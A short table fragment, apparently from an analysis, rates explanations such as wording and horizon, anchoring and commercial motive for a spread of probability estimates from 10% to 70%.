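| Wording and horizon | Strong for much of the spread between the figures | Doesn't apply |
| Anchoring | Moderate for the repeated 10%, weak for the estimates from 33% to 70% | Untested |
| Commercial motive | Weak. It fits the timing but not the resignation, the former employees or the investors' reaction | Doesn't apply |
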